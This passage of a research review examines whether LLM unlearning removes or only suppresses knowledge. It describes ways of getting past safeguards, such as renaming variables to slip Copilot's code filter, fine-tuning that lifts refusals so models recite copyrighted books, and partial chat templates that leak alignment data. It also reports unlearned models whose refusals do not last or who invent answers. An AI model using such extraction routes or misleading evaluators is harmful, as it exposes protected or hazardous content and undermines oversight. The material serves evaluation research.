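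Shah and colleagues interpret the score as knowledge entanglement, or how closely a fact is connected to the rest of the model's knowledge. Before unlearning, the model tended to answer prompts with higher scores correctly more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations were weaker after WHP, at 0.16 to 0.33, and negative after gradient ascent, at −0.14 to −0.25. They conclude that WHP suppresses the model's answers but leaves access to the facts intact, whereas gradient ascent does the most damage to well-connected facts.

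To test this, they rewrote prompts to change the score while still asking for the same fact. Raising low scores increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after WHP but reduced them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Lowering high scores reduced correct answers from 74% to 12% after WHP but increased them from 37% to 62% after gradient ascent.

These shifts match the correlations, but the starting figures do not. Before rewriting, the gradient-ascent models answered 37% of the high-scoring prompts correctly and 13% of the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation would produce. Authority prompts, which had the highest average score of the four framings, also beat plain questions in all eight comparisons after gradient ascent. The selected prompts may have been unusual, but entanglement doesn't explain all of the results.

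The original model's score also affects how to read a recovery rate. Llama-2-13B answered 55.5% of the senator prompts correctly before WHP and 50.6% after, so the second figure alone could overstate how much it forgot. Shah and colleagues also separated plausible wrong answers from fabricated or incoherent ones. After gradient ascent, prompts with higher scores were more likely to produce fabricated or incoherent answers, a change that a count of correct answers would miss.

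### Recalling an algorithm or working it out again

A model can work out some of the content it was trained to avoid without recalling it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to test whether models could rediscover 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They trained models to answer questions about an algorithm without revealing it, then gave them programming problems that required an equally efficient solution. The models could run code and revise failed attempts, and each had 128 trials per algorithm.

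In a separate test, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged but blocked it from producing tokens that begin algorithm names. They didn't run this test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | Original | Names blocked | Unlearned, no hints | Unlearned, step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 30.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | – | 6.6% | 46.6% |
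| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 35.2% | 73.2% |

Without hints, all three unlearned models always failed to recover nine of the algorithms, but they often recovered simpler ones. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still solved 96.1% of the problems that called for Kadane's algorithm, a short method for finding the run of numbers with the largest sum. A model could plausibly work that method out afresh, but it could also have kept some memory of it, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

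Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent these algorithms, because they reason that leftover memory can only add to the successes. This would hold if unlearning had not affected the model's ability to derive an algorithm, but the training may have weakened that ability. A response that correctly stated the algorithm's central mechanism earned no reward, even if it presented the mechanism as a fresh derivation. The training therefore discouraged rediscovery as well as recall, so some of the failures may result from suppression.

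The majority-vote algorithm, a short algorithm that finds the item making up more than half of a list, is a possible example. The two thinking models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B, originally solved its problems about 95% of the time. After unlearning, neither solved any without hints. With step-by-step hints they succeeded 100% and 87.5% of the time, so they could still write the code.

Blocking the names gives even clearer evidence that a model can fail at a task without the relevant knowledge having been removed. On problems that called for the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two, the success rate fell from 69.5% to zero in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 93.0% to zero in Gemma-4-12B, although the weights hadn't changed. Some blocked tokens also occur in ordinary reasoning, but the models' scores on general coding and mathematics tests fell far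 less. Blocking the name apparently made the method much harder for the models to recall.

Arbitrary answers can help a tester tell recall from derivation. A model may work out an efficient algorithm from the requirements of a programming problem, but it can't work out Oskeld's code or Al-Kuwaiti's prize from general knowledge. For content that a model could derive, the tester needs a comparison model that was not trained on it, and Zhao and colleagues judged that training one for each algorithm would cost too much.

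### Refusals that do not last

Testers usually count a refusal as a failure to recover the content. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, examined whether refusals to answer WMDP biology questions lasted when they followed up with a second question. Their measure is

refusals in both rounds = first-round refusal rate × share of those refusals that last

A model trained with RMU and then trained further to say "I don't know" refused 63.4% of the questions in the first round but only 26.2% in both rounds, so about 41% of its refusals lasted. A model trained with RMU alone refused just 1.4% of the questions and could make things up instead. For example, it gave a false description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks.

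Gu and colleagues call both unstable refusals and invented answers dishonest. Measuring recovery requires separating the two, because a model that stops refusing may give the right answer, a wrong one or nonsense. The evidence of hidden knowledge is better for IDK+AP, a method that trains models to refuse, because the model refused many open-ended questions but still did well on the multiple-choice version.

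A model can also answer "I don't know" because of where that option appears in the list. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, and models trained with methods based on gradient ascent often chose it. When the researchers replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather, the models kept choosing the last option. When they randomized the option's position, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected by chance.

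ReVa, the researchers' own method, trains the model further after RMU. It moves the model's activations on the forget set towards a direction taken from prompts the model had refused, whereas RMU uses a random direction. The model then refused 60.9% of questions in the first round and 45.4% in both rounds. A refusal is more useful to a user than an invented answer, but a tester can't infer from it whether the content has been removed from the weights.

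### Measuring the change without asking for the content

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026), the test doesn't depend on recovering an answer. It measures how strongly the loss on a set of texts C depends on each weight θᵢ:

Fᵢ(C) = average over texts in C of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

The main score is the relative change in these values after unlearning, ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate it for the forget set, for related text that the model should retain, and for general text. The table compares these changes with Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy losses, as shares of the original score, after unlearning WMDP's content.

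| Method | Change: forget set | Change: related text | Change: general text | Accuracy lost: forget set | Accuracy lost: related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

Gradient ascent cut accuracy on the forget set the most, but it also caused a large change on general text, which suggests that it damaged the whole model. Judged by accuracy, DPO looks mild and slightly selective, but the internal change was more than twice as large for related text as for the forget set. Across 12 methods, the internal and behavioural measures of selectivity were essentially uncorrelated.

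The internal measure is also uncertain. Ataee and Triantafillou classify RMU as partly localised because the change was larger on the forget set than on related text, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures overlap. They also say that a large change can mean the knowledge was removed, suppressed or made reachable by a new internal route. RMU produced a substantial change, but a relearning test restored about 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects.

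On TOFU, most methods produced almost no internal change in the Llama and Zephyr models. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning may need only a small change to remove, or the methods may have failed to remove them. For the two authors in Gupta and colleagues' study, measuring internal change would therefore not replace running the same prompts on a model that had not been trained on those authors.

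## Memorised passages: when a model that does not recite starts to

A model is less likely to guess a long passage correctly than a fact. A model that was not trained on a novel might correctly guess where its author was born, but it would almost certainly never produce a hundred consecutive words of the book. Verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word, is therefore strong evidence that the weights hold the passage. A match of only a few words is much weaker evidence, because any two novels share common phrases.

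### Continuing a passage from its opening

The standard test gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the original words. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if s directly follows some k-token string p in the training data, and the model produces s when given p and always choosing the most likely next token. For example, if a school newsletter in the training data contains "Marta Oskeld's locker code is 4719", and the model completes the first five words with 4719, the code is extractable.

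Carlini and colleagues tested whether GPT-Neo, a family of open models, could reproduce 50-token continuations from its training data. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share reproduced by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the number of times a passage appeared in the training data and with the length of the prompt. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33% of the continuations when given a 50-token prompt and 65% when given a 450-token prompt. The sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so these figures overstate the rates for the training data as a whole.

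To see how much guessing contributed, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

Models recite more memorised text when given longer prompts, so a test with short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorised. The need for a long prompt also limits who can get the text out, since someone who doesn't have a book can't type 450 tokens of it.

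Some newer models need far less help to recite memorised text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to extract almost the whole book. Memorisation varies so much between books that an average over many of them reveals little about any one.

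### Copies with small changes

A developer can block exact copies without any training by checking a model's output against its training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter called MemFree that checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of a set length that appears in the training data, the filter rules it out and the model picks another.

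MemFree stops every exact copy above the set length, but the models often produced near-copies instead, with a spelling mistake, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". The filter doesn't change the weights, and one altered token leaves the preceding text almost identical to the original, so the original continuation remains likely.

A change in the prompt can have the same effect. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. With the filter on, Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. It did complete the function, with French variable names, after Ippolito and colleagues translated the names in the prompt into French, and it produced the whole function as comments when they put a comment mark before each line.

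Counting near-copies also raises estimates of how much a model has memorised. Ippolito and colleagues repeated Carlini and colleagues' test but accepted any continuation above a threshold of similarity to the original, which at most doubled the count. They warn that people might not regard all of these continuations as copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures the probability of a near-copy directly. For one passage, the probability was zero for an exact copy but 0.863 for a copy within five edits.

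### Books that fine-tuned models recite

Commercial chatbots usually decline to recite long passages from copyrighted books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning can make them recite such passages, even from books that aren't in the fine-tuning data. They divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write the original excerpt from its summary, its length and the author's name. For GPT-4o and Gemini, they used the companies' own fine-tuning services, which are available to customers.

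For the test, they gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Their main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in spans of at least five words:

C = (1/N) Σⱼ cⱼ

N is the number of words in the book, and cⱼ is 1 if word j belongs to such a span in any of the model's responses and 0 otherwise. The researchers excluded phrases that already appeared in the summary.

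The researchers collected 100 responses to each summary. A passage that appears in only 2% of responses has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100. Coverage therefore measures what a persistent user could extract, which is much more than a typical response contains.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36% over 81 books, and its longest recited span was 26 words. After fine-tuning on other books by the same author, the three models averaged 35.24% over 30 books. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, they averaged 48.54% over 51 books by 32 other authors. The higher average doesn't mean that Murakami's novels increase coverage more than an author's own books do, because the 51 books include more bestsellers, such as *Twilight*, and coverage was higher for popular books. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of ratings on Goodreads was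 0.70.

Liu and colleagues estimated the chance level by comparing the fine-tuned models' responses with unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.10%. GPT-4o scored 7.36% before fine-tuning, so its matches are not evidence of memorisation. Its below-chance score isn't evidence of suppression either, because the chance level comes from fine-tuned models, which write more like novelists and so probably share more common phrases with novels.

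The true chance level for these tests is probably higher than 11%, because a response based on a summary of the right book shares that book's characters and events. The table of GPT-4o's results before and after fine-tuning on Murakami shows why this matters.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest span before | Longest span after | Spans over 20 words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
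| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 words | 467 words | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 12 words | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 words | 15 words | 0 |

GPT-4o covered 43% of *The Love Hypothesis* without reciting more than 17 words in a row. That coverage could come from many small memorised pieces, or largely from stock phrases that suit a romantic novel. Prompting the model with a summary of a novel published after its training would help to separate the two. The long spans must have been memorised, since nobody could guess 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*.

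Across the 51 books, 77% of the covered words were in spans of five to nine words. Spans of 20 words or more covered about 6% of an average book. The average coverage of 48.54% therefore overstates how much of these books the models can recite at length. A few books are severe exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where spans of more than 50 words alone covered 69% of the text.

The models often recited a different part of the book from the one in the summary. GPT-4o did this in 39.9% of its recited spans longer than 20 words, Gemini in 21.1% and DeepSeek in 14.3%. The recited excerpt tended to resemble the summary in meaning. For *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries produced the same excerpt. A writer using such a model could therefore receive copied text without asking for that scene.

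### Whether fine-tuning lifted a suppression

The long passages must have been in the weights before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data did not contain them. Fine-tuning could have brought them out in two ways. It could have undone earlier training that kept the model from reciting, or it could have taught the model to retrieve a passage when given a summary of it, which it could not do before. The second would resemble Jang, Kim and Lee's experiment, in which practice with a form of request on some facts made other facts easier to retrieve.

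The best evidence that fine-tuning lifted a suppression comes from Llama-3.1-405B, because Meta released it both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to act as an assistant. Liu and colleagues measured coverage of the same books at each stage. Coverage reached 92.0% in the pretrained version and was between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

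Coverage measures responses to summaries, so the pretrained model could apparently produce the text from a summary without being trained to. Instruction tuning stopped it from doing so, and fine-tuning largely restored the ability. Instruction tuning may have had this effect without any penalty on reciting. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, found that training on a general-purpose set of instruction examples cut Llama-3.1-8B's recitation of book passages from 16.0% to 1.8%, so learning to answer like an assistant may be enough to make a model stop continuing books.

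A control experiment by Liu and colleagues complicates this explanation. They fine-tuned models on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf and, separately, on machine-written stories under an invented author's name, using the same task of expanding a summary. Training on Woolf led the models to recite *The Handmaid's Tale* about as much as training on Murakami did, while training on the machine-written stories produced almost no long spans of recited text. This suggests that learning the task is not enough to lift the suppression, and that not all fine-tuning text will do so.

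Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text must overlap with the pretraining data. When a model trains on Woolf, it can lower its loss by recalling her words, and this may strengthen recall in general. The machine-written stories give the model nothing to recall, but they also differ from Woolf in style, and a model trained on them may be less likely to produce a published novelist's sentences. Fine-tuning on good human fiction that the model had never seen would test whether overlap or style matters more.

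Two other explanations look unlikely. Replacing Murakami with randomly chosen authors gave nearly the same coverage for each test book (r = 0.98), so the effect was not specific to Murakami's work. The amount of original wording in a summary barely predicted how long a passage the model recited (correlations within 0.09 of zero). *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, a news summary of the study, points out that Liu and colleagues reported no test without the instruction to imitate the author. That instruction can't explain the rise by itself, because GPT-4o also received it before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models might recite less without it.

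The question remains open for GPT-4o, whose pretrained version isn't public. The answer matters for choosing a safeguard, but less for copyright law. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The recited passages are evidence against that claim, whichever explanation is right. Liu and colleagues add that in two recent American cases, judges who accepted training on books as fair use had seen no evidence that the models reproduced those books. A court might weigh the fair use defence differently if suppression fails after ordinary fine-tuning.

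### The opening of a chat as a prompt

Models can also recite the data that developers use to turn them into assistants. A model usually sees chat template markers only in the later stages of training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave OLMo 2 13B just the opening of the chat template, up to the marker that begins the user's turn. The model wrote its own question and then answered it.

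The researchers compared a million of these outputs with the 939,000 examples from OLMo's supervised fine-tuning. They found very few close copies when they compared the texts letter by letter. They then used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and counted an output as memorised if its similarity to a training example was at least 0.95. They estimated that letter-by-letter comparison would have missed at least nine tenths of the memorised data.

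Similarity of meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long exact match, since a model could invent a new mathematics question that resembles an old one. A reference model never trained on the old questions would show how often this happens. Some individual matches are still convincing. One output changed several answer options in an arithmetic question but repeated the original's garbled notation, in which powers had turned into ordinary digits. A model working out the solution from scratch would be unlikely to make the same formatting errors.

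The template's opening modestly raised average similarity to the nearest training example, from 0.857 with only the marker for the start of a text to 0.892. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can link behaviour to chat markers. Ordinary users never send half a template, so the result also shows how a distribution shift can expose training data. Users of closed models usually can't send one, because the provider's software adds the markers.

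Barbero and colleagues also found that, after reinforcement learning, Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B recited one of its training questions word for word. Some training questions became about a million times as likely as they had been before reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers because the method rewards the model's answers and does not directly train it to predict the questions. They did not test responses that a model saw only as the rejected half of a DPO pair, which would be the closest parallel to Roger's penalised passwords.

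### Training a model to prefer paraphrase

Most avoidance training targets a particular text. Chen and colleagues instead tried to make a model less likely to recite any text, using a method they call ParaPO. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully. Another model paraphrased each passage, and they then used DPO to train the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

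The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. For web and book passages, it gives the share of prompts for which the model's continuation overlapped substantially with the original. For creative writing, it gives the share of 11-grams (runs of 11 consecutive units of text) that also appear in a large collection of web text and books. The last column shows how often the model could quote a public-domain book or poem on request, so higher is better in that column.

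| Training | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Gradient ascent on book passages | 28.2% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| NPO on book passages | 28.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary training on paraphrases | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
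| ParaPO on memorised passages | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

Gradient ascent and NPO almost eliminated recitation of the book passages, but those passages came from the dataset used for their training. They made little difference in creative writing, where the prompts contained no text from a known source. ParaPO reduced recitation on all three kinds of prompt, although its training data contained none of the test passages. The reduction was only about a third for web passages and a quarter for creative writing.

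ParaPO may carry over because the penalised text in all its training examples is unusually predictable to the model. On documents outside the training data, it reduced the probability of text mainly where the original model had been most confident. The model could therefore have learned to depart from very predictable text in general. This would also reduce recitation that people want, and requested quotations did fall from 26.5% to 1.5%.

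The model seems to depart from a passage only after reciting some of it. In stories, the share of 5-grams found in the large collection fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.4%, while the share of 11-grams fell from 17.3% to 14.0%. A user could perhaps get a whole passage by supplying the next few words whenever the model departs from it, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

So that the model could still quote, they also trained a version that follows a setting in the system prompt. The preferred text was the paraphrase under "Copying: No" and the original under "Copying: Yes". They mixed in general preference data to protect the model's other abilities. The next table gives the results for Tülu 3 8B.

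| Version and system prompt | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Original, told not to copy | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| ParaPO, "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| ParaPO, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The last two rows come from the same weights, so the difference between them is due to suppression. Changing one word in the system prompt raises the rate of correct quotations from 10.5% to 27.5%. This doesn't establish that ordinary ParaPO leaves passages equally intact, because the version with the switch was trained to recite under "Copying: Yes". The training used only these two system prompts, so it is also unclear whether a differently worded permission would have the same effect.

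Without the general preference data, "Copying: No" cut recitation of web passages to 0.1%. But the model's score on a test of helpful answers fell from 32.8 to 5.2, so much of that reduction may have happened because the model had become worse at responding to anything. Chen and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models usually memorise more. They also did not test whether a ParaPO model still avoids recitation after fine-tuning on plot summaries, the procedure that worked on GPT-4o.

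### Changing every sixth token

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, start from the narrower aim of preventing exact reproduction of a known text while keeping the model's understanding of it. A model should still be able to discuss Harry Potter, for example, without reciting the books. Their method selects target tokens at regular intervals, usually leaving five tokens between one target and the next. At each target, training moves the model's probabilities q towards q₋, the same probabilities with the target removed and the others scaled up to sum to 1:

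L = λ_f KL(q ‖ q₋) + λ_m L_maintain

The constants λ_f and λ_m weight the two terms. q covers only the ten most likely tokens. If the model gives "pointing" a probability of 0.90 and two alternatives 0.06 and 0.04, the alternatives' new probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. L_maintain keeps the probabilities at all other positions close to their original values.

Russinovich and Salem first trained four models to memorise ten invented articles of about 380 words. Before they applied Obliviate, the longest word sequence that the models' output shared with an article averaged more than 360 words. Afterwards the average was four or five. Results were similar for passages from well-known books that the models had learned in pretraining. The researchers prompted the models with 8 to 20 tokens from several points in each text and reported the worst case. Most scores on four general benchmarks changed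 by less than one percentage point, but Qwen-2.5-7B lost about two points on one of them.

A shared sequence of four or five words doesn't rule out a near-copy like those Ippolito and colleagues found, since changing every sixth word of a text could give the same figure. But that would preserve about two thirds of the original's pairs of adjacent words, and the score for shared pairs also fell sharply. The models therefore seem to have stopped following the passage altogether. This is a little surprising, because MemFree also substitutes the next most likely token, and models often return to the original afterwards. Obliviate's more frequent substitutions may leave too little correct text for the models to find their way back, or its training may have weakened their memory of the rest of the passage as well.

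The researchers also ran an automated search for any prompt, however strange, that would make a Llama model produce the opening sentences of a Harry Potter book. They counted a sentence as memorised only if a prompt shorter than the sentence could produce it. After Obliviate, the original sentences needed prompts about as long as those for reworded versions that the model had never seen. This tests more than ordinary prompts alone would, and the reworded versions roughly show how the model would behave if it had never been trained on the originals, though for only five sentences.

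Obliviate is designed to suppress memorised passages. Russinovich and Salem intend it for ordinary use and acknowledge that a determined person could still extract information, for instance through a series of yes-or-no questions. The method also skips any token with a probability of 100%, because the model has no sensible alternative. Because the maintain term preserves the model's predictions between target tokens, someone who supplied the correct token at each target should still be able to get the next five tokens from the model.

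## What suppression changes inside the network

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompting a model and judging its answers. If the model avoids the content on every prompt a tester tries, this evidence can't show whether the weights still hold the content. Some researchers therefore study the network's activations, change them, or briefly retrain the model and see what content returns.

### Neurons, the residual stream and directions

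For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which works as a running sum. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it, and the model converts the final sum into logits. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. A neuron calculates one number, its activation, from the current stream, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number:

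h_new = h_old + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Neuron j adds aⱼwⱼ to the residual stream h, where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and wⱼ is a fixed vector. If uᵢ is the vector that the model uses to score token i, the neuron directly changes that token's logit by about aⱼ(wⱼ · uᵢ).

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the direct question about Oskeld's locker code, and w · u is 1.5 for the token 47. The neuron then raises the logit of 47 by 3. Avoidance training could reduce the neuron's activation to zero, or it could leave the neuron unchanged and make another one, in a later layer, lower the same logit by 3. The model would answer the direct question the same way after either change. But in the second case, the residual stream still carries the code through the layers between the two neurons, and the model may output it on a prompt that doesn't activate the later neuron.

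Researchers also study directions in the stream, each a fixed vector d of length 1. The product h · d measures how far the stream extends along d. Researchers remove a direction by replacing h with h − (h · d)d, which leaves the part of h perpendicular to d unchanged. In Jang, Kim and Lee's models, which had no avoidance training, one direction largely controlled recall.

Many researchers had stopped analyzing single neurons, partly because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts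 at once about 1% of the time or less.

Facts are harder to isolate. A Chinese news article about the research, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that for 15 of 18 facts, researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. When they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Neurons like the one for "John" are used in recalling several facts, so deleting every neuron that contributes to one answer can damage others. Avoidance training is easier than deletion if it can leave those neurons unchanged and alter the processing around them.

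### What an internal test can establish

The table compares four kinds of test. In each case, failing to find the content is weaker evidence than finding it.

| Test | What finding the content establishes | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of possible answers | The model can tell the right answer from the others | Suppression may have disturbed the ranking too |
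| Train a classifier to read the answer from activations | The prompt brings information about the answer into the activations | The weights may hold the answer without this prompt retrieving it |
| Remove a direction or restore some neurons | The rest of the network can still produce the answer | The block may be somewhere else |
| Retrain on other facts | The weights held the tested facts, if a never-trained model gains nothing | Each fact may have its own block |

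Deeb and Roger point out that classifiers applied to RMU models do not reach high accuracy, although jailbreaks can still extract hazardous information from these models. RMU disrupts the activations that a classifier reads, so the classifier may fail while the weights still hold the information.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly, which showed that it had the knowledge. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The weights were the same both times, so suppression caused the whole fall. The score is close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas a model that always avoided the right option would have scored zero.

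Goel and colleagues traced the errors to attention, the part of each layer that moves information from one token to another. Signs of harmful intent interacted with a refusal-linked feature (a pattern of activation that researchers can interpret), and attention to the correct option then fell. Countering this feature raised accuracy to 93%. They describe the work as preliminary, but it is a known case of suppression in which changing a small part of the activations restored most answers.

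### Ranking the answers instead of asking for one

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied publicly available models that had been made to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The figures below come from 新智元's account.

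WMDP's cybersecurity part has 1,987 four-choice questions. On the usual test, in which the model picks a letter, some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

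A model that ranked the answers at random would put the correct one first 25% of the time. The true baseline may be higher, as with WMDP's biology questions, but 新智元 gives no figure for a model never trained on cybersecurity text. The upper end of the scale is also uncertain, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses.

Suppose the original model either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options, and got 45% of the questions right. It knew about 27% of the answers, then, and guessed another 18% correctly. If a new scoring method made it guess again, a model that had lost no knowledge would rank the right answer first on about 69% of the questions it had previously got right. On these assumptions, a share of just over half would mean that most of the knowledge remained. The model probably wouldn't guess entirely afresh, though, because its biases may carry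 over from one test to the other.

The other nine models seemed to have forgotten most of the answers, but they had not necessarily lost the knowledge. In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions. Unlearning had shifted these models' activations in one common direction when they processed cybersecurity questions, and removing that direction raised the share to between 72% and 84%. If these shares cover the same set of questions, the K-FADE and CUT models were among the nine.

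This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone. The researchers removed the same direction for every question, and a single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions. The network must have used information from its own weights to favour the right answers.

In several of the tested models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning also made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Removing a single fact in the earlier experiments often took more neurons than that. This is slightly weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning than the result from removing a direction, because the restored neurons may themselves bring back part of the knowledge. Restoring an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the choice of neurons mattered.

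### Disruption triggered by the topic

Shone and Dunlap compare one way of lowering accuracy to a backdoor, a hidden response that a model produces only when its input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger is cybersecurity text, which changes the model's activations in a way that disrupts the rest of its computation. On other subjects, the model works much as before. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way.

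RMU's loss can produce such a mechanism. A model can satisfy both terms of the loss by detecting hazardous text and adding a large disturbance to the activations only on that text. The loss does not require changes to the later layers that would otherwise have used the information.

This corresponds to the topic rule in the earlier two-feature example. A model that reliably detects the subject will avoid the content whether the prompt is a direct question, an unfinished sentence or a multiple-choice test, because all of these activate the same trigger. Avoidance can therefore carry over to many kinds of prompts while the knowledge remains in the weights. RMU's results fit this pattern. Jang, Hossain and colleagues could not recover the biology knowledge that RMU had hidden by rewording the questions, but relearning tests could.

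A recovery rate close to zero on many varied prompts is good evidence that suppression is broad, but not that the content is gone from the network. If it remains, someone who can change the weights or activations could recover it without finding a prompt that avoids the trigger.

A trigger can also respond to harmless text. Defensive and offensive computer security share much of their vocabulary, so a broad trigger is likely to disrupt harmless questions too. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found a related problem in six unlearning methods. They tended either to leave knowledge that could be revived by emphasising key words in a prompt, or to be too destructive, disrupting the model's processing of every token in the prompt.

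### Blocking near the output

According to 新智元, in models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the correct answer seemed to emerge partway through the layers, and the network suppressed it again shortly before the output. This makes sense for gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, whose losses directly penalise the probabilities of output tokens. Adjusting the last layers can change those probabilities without altering how the model arrives at an answer.

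A group of neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and with TAR the increase could reach several hundred times. Because these neurons respond to so many kinds of text, they carry little information about a particular question, and making them far more active mainly adds more of the same vector to the residual stream.

That could explain how a model fails a test while still ranking the right answer first. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before computing logits. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by 2 logits, making it about 7.4 times as likely. If the overactive neurons make the stream ten times as long without favouring either answer, rescaling cuts the lead to 0.2 logits. The right answer still ranks first, but it is only about 1.2 times as likely as the best wrong one.

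When the differences between answers are this small, a slight preference for one letter could determine the model's choice on the usual test. An added vector that happens to favour the letter A would push the model towards A whatever the question. This is only a possible explanation, since large activations could also change what later layers do, but it fits the earlier finding that comparing letters and comparing full answers can lead to different conclusions about what a model has lost.

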